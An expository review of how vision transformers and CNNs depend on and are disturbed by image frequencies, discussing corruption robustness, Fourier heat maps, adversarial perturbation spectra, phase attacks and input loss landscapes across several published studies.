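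To test which frequencies a trained classifier relies on, its input images have to be filtered. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) did this and found that ViT-B did better than a ResNet on low-frequency content but worse on high-frequency content. Three other transformers, ConViT, Twins-SVT and Swin, matched ViT-B on low frequencies and outperformed it on high ones, so the weakness at high frequencies is specific to the plain ViT rather than common to all models with attention. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found, using low-pass filtering, that CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture than ViTs do. However, some of the lost accuracy may come from how unfamiliar filtered images are to a trained model, as with black patches in a masking test.

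The heat map measures sensitivity, or how much an added wave disturbs the classifier, while the band-pass test measures reliance, or how much the classifier depends on what was already in the image. A toy classifier shows how much the two can differ. Suppose it adds low-frequency evidence $L$ to high-frequency evidence $H$ and outputs "dog" if the total is positive. A dog photograph has $L = 10$ and $H = -1$, so the total is 9.

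Consider a classifier that is correct when its total score is positive, with the low band contributing 10 and the high band −1. A disturbance of −12 in either band lowers the total from 9 to −3 and causes an error, so the classifier is equally sensitive to both bands. However, it relies only on the low band, because its answer is still right when the high band is deleted, leaving a score of 10, but wrong when the low band is deleted, leaving −1.

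Photographs have a similar imbalance, because most of their energy is at low frequencies. A wave of fixed strength may be small relative to a photograph's low-frequency content but very large relative to its high-frequency content. A model's heat map can therefore be bright at high frequencies even if the model gets little use from them.

### Training with noise helps against noise and hurts in fog

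Yin and colleagues wanted to know why some training methods improve robustness to noise but reduce robustness to fog and low contrast. They subtracted each original image from its corrupted version and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Fog and contrast reduction mostly change low frequencies.

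They then compared versions of ResNet-50. One trained on images with added Gaussian noise. Two others had a fixed filter in front of the network, which removed high frequencies in one case and low frequencies in the other. The last used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, without its brightness and contrast operations. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, with each corruption averaged over its five severities:

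| ResNet-50 version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 44.9% | 41.9% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Noise augmentation | 74.3% | 69.6% | 52.2% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Low-pass filter | 70.8% | 49.0% | 60.0% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| High-pass filter | 75.0% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| AutoAugment | 77.3% | 58.0% | 50.7% | 65.3% | 56.6% |

These versions are deliberate modifications of one architecture, so comparing them gives better evidence about causes than comparing a ViT with a CNN. The two filters are especially informative because they act directly on frequency. Removing high frequencies helped on noise and blur but hurt on fog and contrast, and removing low frequencies did the opposite. Lower clean accuracy cannot explain this pattern, because the low-pass version lost 5.4 points on clean images but 16.8 on fog, and the high-pass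 version gained 7.4 points on fog despite a small loss on clean images.

The high-pass filter kept a square 223 coefficients wide on a grid 224 wide, so it deleted only one row and one column, which contain the average brightness. Fog brightens an image, which may partly explain why the filter helped. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, a high-pass filter made the model slightly worse on fog and contrast too.

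The evidence on adversarial training, from CIFAR-10-C, is more mixed. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 82.8% under shot noise, the grain a camera produces in poor light, but fell from 90.0% to 72.6% in fog. Accuracy under reduced contrast fell by 5.3 points, less than the 9.0 points lost on clean images, so a general loss of accuracy might explain it. The harm from noise augmentation is much clearer, since accuracy fell by 18.0 points in fog and 25.2 under reduced contrast, but by only 2.6 on clean images.

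Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raised mean accuracy across the corruptions from 77% to 81%, but worsened mCE from 100 to 108 (with errors measured relative to the standard model instead of AlexNet). Under brightness changes, for example, error rose from about 5% to 13%. Because mCE averages ratios of errors, this increase counts heavily even though it involved few images.

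The heat maps partly support the frequency account. The standard model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced sensitivity at high frequencies and increased it slightly at the lowest ones.

But a better heat map does not always mean better accuracy on a matching corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on real fog fell at every severity. At the highest severity, it fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise lacked fog's spatial structure. Yin and colleagues also suspect that models can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of a photograph.

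AutoAugment shows that the trade-off between noise and fog is not inevitable. It improved accuracy on both, and on clean images as well.

### Paul and Chen's medians

Paul and Chen made heat maps for ResNet-50, BiT m-r101x3 and ViT L-16 using 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They summarised each map by the percentiles of its cells:

| Percentile | ResNet-50 | BiT m-r101x3 | ViT L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
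| 10th | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| 25th | 30.2% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| 50th (median) | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 90th | 58.9% | 23.0% | 13.1% |
| 95th | 63.6% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

ViT has the lowest error at every percentile. But the median error falls by 24.0 points from ResNet-50 to BiT and by 8.8 from BiT to ViT, so 73% of the total drop occurs between the first two models. The share is 59% on the logit scale, which adjusts for low error rates being harder to reduce. Attention cannot explain the drop from ResNet-50 to BiT, because both are CNNs. Paul and Chen suggest larger-scale pre-training and greater network width as reasons for the low sensitivity of both BiT and ViT.

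The ViT figures are also puzzling. In Paul and Chen's masking test, ViT L-16 misclassified 17% of unaltered images, and its published clean error is about 15%. Yet its median error with an added wave is 7.6%. If these are ordinary classification errors, most waves cut the model's mistakes by about half. BiT's median of 16.4% is likewise below its 21% error in the masking test. Random variation in the choice of 1,000 images cannot explain so large a gap for ViT.

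The most likely explanation is that "error" means something else here. It might be the share of images whose predicted class changes when the wave is added, or the error among images that the model first classified correctly. It might also be top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the true label is not among the model's five best guesses. Paul and Chen do not define the error or give the wave's strength. They refer readers to Yin and colleagues, who plot ordinary test error. However, the code module for these maps, *frequency analysis*, can record accuracy or any loss, according to its documentation.

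The meaning of the comparison depends on what the figures count. If they count changed predictions, every model starts from zero, which removes most of the direct effect of clean accuracy. If they are top-5 errors, each model starts from its own clean top-5 error, and ViT's lead includes any advantage it had there. Paul and Chen released the code for these experiments, and anyone reusing the medians should first check it to see what they count.

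Percentiles also discard the location of each error. If the maps cover the full spectrum, low frequencies make up only a small part of them. For instance, the central 63 by 63 square is about 8% of a 224 by 224 grid. The median therefore mostly describes medium and high frequencies, and it would change little even if a model did badly on nearly all the low ones.

### Fog and contrast separate the models

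If ViTs owed their advantage over BiTs to low sensitivity at high frequencies, their lead should be largest on noise and smallest on low-frequency corruptions. Paul and Chen's accuracies at the highest severity, listed here as the range within each family, do not fit this prediction:

| Corruption | Five BiT models | Four ViT models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 26.3–36.3% | 23.3–39.1% |
| Fog | 26.6–31.9% | 33.4–48.0% |
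| Contrast | 16.1–24.4% | 8.8–18.9% |

Every ViT beat every BiT on fog, while three of the four ViTs did worse than every BiT on contrast. At the highest severity, ViT L-16 beat BiT m-r101x3 by 21 points on fog, 3 on Gaussian noise and 1.5 on contrast. Averaged over all five severities, its lead was 12 points on fog, 9 on noise and 2 on contrast. The small lead on noise is therefore partly specific to the highest severity, but the lead is much larger on fog than on contrast in both cases. Paul and Chen noticed that ViTs do poorly on contrast and left the explanation to future research.

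The label "low frequency" hides a difference between the two corruptions. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness $m$:

$$C(X) = m + c\,(X-m), \qquad 0<c<1.$$

Reducing contrast changes the photograph by $C(X)-X = -(1-c)(X-m)$, a scaled-down negative of the photograph. The change has most of its energy at low frequencies because the photograph does. Contrast reduction weakens every wave except the average by the same factor. In the two-by-two example, halving the contrast would reduce the coefficients 8 and 4 to 4 and 2 and leave 24 unchanged.

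Fog also puts a smooth, pale pattern over the image, which a model may be able to discount. A heat map is made by adding waves that are unrelated to the image, so it cannot capture the effect of contrast reduction. Low sensitivity to added waves may well help a model with some corruptions, but it can't explain why ViTs lead on fog and not on contrast.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, argue that attention is a low-pass filter. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which smooths out differences. Suppose a feature alternates between 5 and 1 from patch to patch. If each patch gives 90% of its attention to patches with its own value and 10% to the others, the values become 4.6 and 1.4. The mean is still 3, but the distance from the mean has shrunk from 2 to 1.6. Ten such steps would reduce it to about 0.2. If patches attend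 mainly to their neighbours, fast variation shrinks more than slow variation.

Park and Kim checked this by taking the Fourier transform of a network's feature maps, the grids of values that pass between layers. They compared the strength of the highest frequency with that of zero frequency before and after each layer. Attention layers in a ViT nearly always reduced the high frequencies, except early in the network, where they increased them. The ViT's feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, increased them throughout. Over the whole network, the ViT tended to reduce high frequencies, while a ResNet tended to amplify them.

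*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) makes the stronger, mathematical claim that an attention block can act only as a low-pass filter. On this account, skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), feed-forward layers and multiple heads only slow the loss of high frequencies, since they amplify low and high frequencies alike. Park and Kim's measurements do not fully fit this account, because the feed-forward layers and early attention layers they measured raised high frequencies relative to zero frequency. The mathematical argument concerns bounds on what the layers can do, and a trained network may behave differently within those bounds.

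Attention can also smooth a feature map without making the classifier ignore fine detail in the photograph. Attention in a ViT works on a grid of patches, usually 14 by 14. The fastest variation on such a grid has 7 cycles across the image, while pixels allow up to 112. In the finest possible stripe pattern, columns of pixels alternate between light and dark. Every 16-pixel patch then contains the same stripes, so the pattern adds the same vector to every patch. This is a zero-frequency change on the patch grid, so averaging across patches does not remove it.

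Unlike regular stripes, random pixel noise affects each patch differently, and averaging can reduce the differences. Attention might therefore partly protect against noise without lowering sensitivity to every high-frequency wave in a heat map. Only the first layer, which turns pixels into patch vectors, can filter out the stripes before attention begins.

To test whole models, Park and Kim added random noise restricted to one band of frequencies at a time. The ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the ViT to low-frequency noise. They concluded that ViTs get their information from low frequencies and CNNs from high ones. The toy classifier shows that it is unsafe to infer which frequencies a model relies on from which ones disturb it, although the band-pass tests also support their conclusion. The noise result also does not extend to fog, where every ViT in Paul and Chen's comparison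 beat every BiT.

In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) divided the spectrum of each image into 12 bands and used linear regression to predict the energy in each band from the internal state of a frozen network. In two CLIP models and DINOv2, a self-supervised ViT, the predictions were least accurate after the first layer, most accurate in the middle and less accurate again at the output. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer simply removes more high-frequency information, which should make predictions for the high bands steadily worse with depth.

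However, their method measures something different from Park and Kim's. A middle layer can encode that an image is finely textured without varying rapidly from patch to patch. The method may also partly explain the poor result for the first layer, because energy depends on squared pixel values, and a linear regression on linearly transformed pixels cannot generally recover energy.

### Low-pass filters in robust CLIP models

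Paul and Chen's heat maps and Park and Kim's noise test compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of frequency sensitivity from that of other differences. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further by moving parts of one model into another. They studied CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial images to make the models harder to attack.

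The first layer of these models applies a set of learned filters to each patch. Nie and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the filter weights and subtracted the magnitudes for standard CLIP from those for FARE, one of the fine-tuned versions. FARE's filters were stronger at low frequencies and about equal or weaker at high ones. Adversarial fine-tuning had made the first layer more like a low-pass filter. Only this layer can remove fine stripes before they reach a ViT's attention layers.

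Nie and colleagues went beyond observing this difference in the filters by replacing the first layer of standard CLIP with FARE's and leaving the other layers unchanged. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0%. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks, and here it could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. When they also replaced the attention module in the first block, accuracy rose to 80.7%.

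The experiment shows that fine-tuning the first layer can produce much of the robustness, but not that the low-pass filtering is responsible, because the swap also brings over everything else that fine-tuning changed in that layer. Yin and colleagues give a reason to doubt the filtering explanation, having found that a standard model is not robust at any frequency except perhaps the very lowest. An attacker who can no longer use high frequencies should therefore easily find errors at lower ones. For the same reason, they argue that JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, is a poor defence.

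A cleaner test would add only a low-pass filter to standard CLIP and then attack the combined system. Nie and colleagues' defence, R-Adapt, includes a low-pass filter that slightly blurs the input with a Gaussian. But R-Adapt also makes the first attention block less responsive to the image, so its overall gains can't be attributed to the blur alone. Averaged over 16 classification benchmarks, R-Adapt beat FARE by 10.8 points in clean accuracy and 4.4 points in adversarial robustness.

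Krishnamachari and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a chosen pattern of sensitivity across frequencies, and the resulting models did better on robustness evaluations. This method changes frequency sensitivity more directly than adversarial training does, because the researcher chooses the frequencies. But it still acts on all the weights, so the models may also differ in other ways, including how steeply their loss rises when the image changes.

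## The frequency spectrum of adversarial perturbations

To make a Fourier heat map, a researcher adds a wave of a chosen frequency to the test images and counts the errors. A researcher can instead attack the model without restricting the frequencies, then measure which ones the attack used. Paul and Chen did this for a ViT and two CNNs. The ViT's perturbations covered more of the spectrum, which they took as a sign of robustness.

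### How to compute the spectrum

1. Find the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the model's label for an image. The usual tool is DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. PGD is less suitable because it works within a fixed budget instead of looking for the smallest change.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the perturbation as a sum of cosine waves.
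3. Square each coefficient to get the energy at that frequency.
4. Average the energies over many images.

For a row of $N$ pixels, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the coefficients as

$$g_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \delta_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k>0.$$

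For an image, we apply the one-dimensional DCT to every row and then to every column of the result. Unlike Fourier coefficients, DCT coefficients are real numbers. Plots usually show the lowest frequency in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right.

Take two perturbations of a four-pixel row, each changing every pixel by one unit:

| Perturbation | Energy at $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
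|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 3.41 | 0 | 0.59 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 3.41 |

The energies in each row add up to 4, the sum of the squared pixel changes. The first perturbation has 85% of its energy at the lowest frequency above zero, and the second has 85% at the highest, but the average of their spectra has 2 units at each of these frequencies. A wide average spectrum can therefore come from perturbations that each have a narrow spectrum. Doubling a perturbation quadruples its energy, so images that need large perturbations dominate the average unless the researcher rescales the perturbations first.

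### Close boundaries and useful features

Paul and Chen took the method from *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020). A decision boundary is the set of images for which two classes tie for the highest score. An image's margin within a set of directions is the size of the smallest perturbation, built only from those directions, that changes the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network's decision boundaries lie close to images only along directions that help tell the training classes apart.

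They first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which one direction determined the label and the other 99 held noise. The trained network's median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise directions. In a three-dimensional subspace chosen at random from all 100 dimensions, the median was 27.9, because such a subspace usually overlaps slightly with the informative direction. The contrast in margin between informative and noise directions therefore shrinks when the measured directions do not line up with the features.

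Nobody knows the informative directions of real photographs in advance, so the team measured margins in blocks of neighbouring DCT frequencies. CNNs trained on ImageNet or MNIST (handwritten digits) had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even across frequencies.

This pattern could have come from the architecture instead of the data. To check, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. The margins for MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too, though not as an exact mirror image. They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, and the network's margins at those frequencies became large. These experiments changed the data but kept the type of network the same, so the results are good evidence that features in the data cause the pattern of margins.

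However, we cannot infer from a small margin how much accuracy depends on a band. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 93.0% of normal test images correctly but only 27.5% of low-pass ones, while the network trained on low-pass images scored 89.7% on normal images. The ordinary network's boundaries relied on high-frequency features, even though training without those features lowered accuracy on normal images by about three points. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested no ViTs, so applying their reasoning to ViTs assumes that ViTs form boundaries in the same way.

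### Does a wider spread mean more robustness?

Paul and Chen ran DeepFool on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, BiT m-r50x3 and ViT B-16. To save computation, they used smaller versions of BiT and ViT than in the masking and heat-map tests. They expected the CNNs' perturbations to concentrate at low frequencies and the ViT's to cover the whole spectrum, and their plots broadly match this. They conclude that an attack on ViT has to affect almost the entire spectrum, while attacks on BiT and ResNet-50 can affect less of it.

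This conclusion does not follow, because DeepFool looks for the cheapest perturbation, and others may work too. The geometry is easiest to see in a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a boundary at $w^\top x = 0$. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give its margin in any subspace $S$ as

$$m_S = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\lVert P_S w\rVert},$$

where $P_S w$ is the part of $w$ that lies in $S$. The smallest unrestricted perturbation points along $w$ and has size $m = |w^\top x|/\lVert w\rVert$. If a share $s$ of its energy lies in a given band, the margin within that band is therefore $m/\sqrt{s}$. Here are three hypothetical models, with the spectrum divided into four bands:

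| Model | Share of energy in each band | Smallest perturbation at any frequency | Smallest perturbation in the lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 25% in each | 1 | 2 |
| C | 25% in each | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Models B and C have the same spread, yet C is four times easier to fool. Models A and B have different spreads but are equally easy to fool for an attacker who can use any frequency. Model B has an advantage against an attacker confined to the lowest band, who needs a perturbation twice as large but still succeeds. Deep networks are not linear, so the exact formula will not hold for them, but the spectrum's shape still does not show the perturbation's size. DeepFool outputs this size, but Paul and Chen do not report it.

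Adversarial training can make networks more robust while their perturbations stay concentrated in a narrow part of the spectrum, which is a reason to doubt that a wide spread signals robustness. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that this training increased margins at all frequencies, and most at high ones. Yet on CIFAR-10, the perturbations the attack produced during training had most of their energy at low frequencies and hardly any at high ones.

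An observation in Paul and Chen's appendix is also hard to reconcile with the DeepFool result. They compared PGD perturbations for BiT m-r101x3 and ViT L-16 and found that ViT's were generally smoother. A smoother perturbation has relatively less energy at high frequencies. But in the DeepFool test, BiT's perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies than ViT's, so BiT's should have looked smoother.

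The two observations may still be compatible, since they involve different attacks and model sizes. The description "smoother" also comes from looking at pictures of perturbations, not from measuring their spectrum. A ViT's perturbations may also be smooth within each patch but jump at the patch edges, which would put some energy at high frequencies. Running both attacks on the same models and computing the DCT of each perturbation would show whether the observations conflict. Until then, the wide spread may be specific to DeepFool or to ViT B-16.

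### Attacks on phase and on single bands

If ViTs were robust because attackers had to disturb the whole spectrum, attacks confined to part of it should work badly. To test specific parts, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built attacks that change only the magnitudes of an image's Fourier coefficients, only their angles (called phases), or the pixel values directly. They designed each attack to raise the classification loss while keeping the image close to the original.

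To compare the attacks fairly, they measured the resulting damage to the image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a higher value means less damage. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

with MSE the mean squared pixel change. At 40 decibels (dB), the typical change is 0.01, or about 2.5 steps of an 8-bit image. At 50 dB it is less than one step.

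The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack was the strongest against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. When perturbations were large enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under the pixel attack but more vulnerable under the magnitude and phase attacks. For very small perturbations (above about 45 to 50 dB), however, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets under the magnitude and phase attacks, and all the transformers were more robust under the pixel attack. A claim that one architecture is more robust therefore has to specify both the attack and its strength.

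The phase attack mainly distorted high frequencies when it targeted ResNet-50 and low frequencies when it targeted the transformers. Kim and colleagues then restricted it to either the lowest two or the highest one of ten frequency regions. Against ViT-B, attacking the full spectrum was most effective and attacking the highest region was least effective. Against ResNet-50, attacking the highest region worked better than attacking the full spectrum.

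The ResNet-50 result shows that the optimiser failed to find the best unrestricted perturbations. An attacker with access to every frequency can choose to change only the high ones, so the best unrestricted attack must be at least as strong as the best high-frequency one. These success rates therefore depend both on how vulnerable the model is in each band and on how easily the optimiser can search that band.

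Phase attacks also tend to alter low frequencies most, because low-frequency coefficients are usually much larger in photographs and the same change of angle moves a larger coefficient further. Turning a coefficient of magnitude 100 by 0.1 radians moves it by about 10, whereas the same turn moves a coefficient of magnitude 1 by only about 0.1. This difference in magnitude may explain part of the low-frequency distortion in the attacks on transformers, but it does not explain why the same method produced high-frequency distortion for ResNet-50.

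Kim and colleagues also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B predicted the class of the image that supplied the phases in 33.92% of cases, compared with 2.04% for ResNet-50. Both models predicted the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes in less than 0.3% of cases. This supports the idea that ViT-B depends heavily on phase. ViT-B also kept 85.6% accuracy after they reduced every magnitude by 90%, but this test is less informative. Scaling all the magnitudes equally dims the whole image without changing the relative strengths of the waves, so the test measures tolerance of dark images.

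Mondal and Jagtap think self-attention causes the weakness to phase attacks because it emphasises the global structure that phase encodes. But training also affects vulnerability. DeiT-S trained partly to imitate a CNN was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, like a ResNet, while DeiT-S trained without that imitation was more vulnerable to the phase attack. Both versions use attention, and Kim and colleagues did not identify which components cause the vulnerability, leaving that to future work.

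### Filtering images after the attack

Another way to find out which frequencies matter is to attack an image normally and then remove some frequencies from the result. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied circular low-pass filters of increasing width to clean and attacked images. For CIFAR-10 they used a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and with three other attacks, including AutoAttack.

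For four CNNs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same on clean and attacked images when the filter kept only low frequencies. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero. The extra detail at first helped the model recognise the object, but the harm from the perturbation later outweighed that benefit. For ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that low and middle frequencies cause much of the harm to transformers, while middle and high frequencies cause most of the harm to CNNs.

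A model that cannot recognise a heavily blurred clean image has no accuracy for an attack to reduce. If ViTs recognise blurred images better than CNNs do, they could show a larger gap at low frequencies even if the attack does equal damage there. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean version, which kept the picture sharp. They also did the reverse. For a standard ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies of the attack did most of the harm. They report this test only for ResNet-18, so the evidence for ViTs comes from filtered images.

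The filter was also applied after the attack, without the attacker's knowledge, so the 40% peak does not mean that a CNN with such a filter would resist an attack designed for the combined system.

### Why studies find different frequencies

Paul and Chen found low-frequency perturbations for CNNs, whereas Kim et al. and Chen et al. found that higher frequencies harmed CNNs more. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) notes that such contradictions are common in this literature. Maiya et al. argue that adversarial perturbations have no typical frequency and that their spectrum depends on the dataset.

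Using mainly ResNet-18, they measured how strongly the model's highest class score responded to each DCT frequency of a PGD perturbation. The response was concentrated at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. VGG-16, another CNN, showed the same pattern, so it is not specific to ResNets.

They also trained networks on images with random frequencies removed. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. This fits Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' account, because ImageNet networks depend more on low frequencies and their decision boundaries are closer at those frequencies.

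Image resolution complicates comparisons between datasets. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles, while a 224-pixel ImageNet image can hold 112, so the highest frequency in CIFAR-10 is fairly low for ImageNet. But Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet images, trained new models and still found the difference from CIFAR-10, so resolution alone cannot explain it. Chen and colleagues' detailed results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to the ImageNet models that Paul and Chen compared.

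The type of attack affects the spectrum because limiting the change to each pixel alters the perturbation's shape. The standard $\ell_\infty$ version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the gradient over four pixels is the pure cosine (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92), which has all its energy at $k=1$. Its signs are (1, 1, −1, −1), the first perturbation in the four-pixel example, which has 15% of its energy at $k=3$. Taking the signs created high-frequency energy that was not in the gradient. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their $\ell_\infty$ attacks and report similar patterns with $\ell_2$ attacks, which avoid it.

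Adversarial training also changes the spectrum, again depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it moved the vulnerable frequencies from high to low, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that low and middle frequencies harm adversarially trained CNNs. On ImageNet, where the vulnerable frequencies were already fairly low, it concentrated them further. Maiya and colleagues also trained models on perturbations restricted to a single frequency, and these models resisted attacks at that frequency, even when it was low. Yin and colleagues found that training on low-frequency noise did not make models more robust to fog, but that result therefore does not extend to adversarial perturbations.

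The spectrum of the perturbations depends on the model as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compared an ordinary model with one that drew more of its information from low frequencies, and found that the second model's perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies. If perturbations for a ViT and a CNN have different spectra on the same images, the two models may therefore use different frequencies. To support a claim about robustness, a researcher would also have to report how large the perturbations were.

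## How the loss changes when the image changes

To measure how much harm a perturbation does, which its frequency spectrum does not show, Paul and Chen attacked ViT L-16 and BiT m-r101x3 in the last of their six experiments and recorded the loss at each step. The ViT's loss rose much more slowly than BiT's, and they concluded that the ViT has a smoother loss landscape.

Here, "loss landscape" means the input loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of changes to the image, with the weights fixed. The weight loss landscape instead varies the weights and keeps the images fixed, though some theorems link its flatness to robustness against changes in the input. The loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label. It is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. The input landscape is flat around an image if the loss rises little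 when the image changes by a set amount.

### Slope and curvature

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss on image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Each entry of the gradient $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel value. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how these slopes change as the pixel values change.

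Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. The slope term is the sum of the products $g_i\delta_i$, so the attacker can maximise each product separately by setting $\delta_i$ to $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. Each pixel value then contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$, and the largest first-order rise is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} g^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

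With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) raises the loss the most, by 0.08. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so even an average absolute gradient of 0.001 adds up to about 150, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.002 would raise the loss by 0.3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this perturbation in a single step. PGD takes many smaller steps because the gradient changes along the way.

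The curvature term accounts for that change. Doubling a perturbation doubles the slope term but quadruples the curvature term, so curvature matters more with larger budgets. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how it affects the smallest perturbation $r^*$ that changes the label. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to change the label, and let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. If the second-order approximation holds,

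$$\lVert r^*\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\lVert g\rVert$ and $c$ both equal to 1, the bound is 1 on a surface without curvature, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 0.33 when $\nu = 12$. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Two models can therefore have the same loss and gradient at an image, yet one may need a perturbation three times as large as the other.

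Measuring curvature requires choosing a scale. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the exact second derivatives of their class scores are zero almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared the gradients at two points a short distance $h$ apart and divided the difference by $h$. Curvature figures for two models are comparable only if both use the same $h$.

### What a surface plot leaves out

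Papers on adversarial robustness often include a three-dimensional plot of the input loss landscape. To make one, a researcher picks an image $x$ and two directions, $u$ and $v$, computes the loss at $x + au + bv$ for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$, and plots the loss as height. One direction is usually the gradient or an adversarial perturbation, and the other is random. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) uses the gradient and a random direction, with a 50-by-50 grid from 0 to 8/255 along each. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a perturbation from a 20-step PGD attack and a random direction in which each entry is +1 or −1.

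A plot of this kind covers two directions out of about 150,000, and the random one is nearly useless for finding weaknesses. If all the entries of the gradient have the same size $s$, changing each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the loss by 150,528 $\epsilon s$ to first order. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel out, and the loss typically changes by only about 388 $\epsilon s$, where 388 is the square root of 150,528. The surface therefore usually looks fairly flat along the random axis, whether or not the model is robust.

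Curvature is just as easy to miss along a random direction, where its expected value is the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is 1,000 and all the others are zero, the mean is less than 0.007. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number photographs) networks they examined, where only a few eigenvalues were large.

The gradient axis is more informative, but the gradient gives the steepest direction only at the original image. A little away from that image, the loss may rise faster in a direction outside the plot. The plot also covers only one image, and how steep it looks depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

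### Paul and Chen's loss curves

Paul and Chen plotted the loss against the number of PGD steps instead of drawing a surface. They averaged the loss over 100 images that both models classified correctly and also showed its standard deviation. In an appendix, they added curves for five individual images, which they say they did not cherry-pick.

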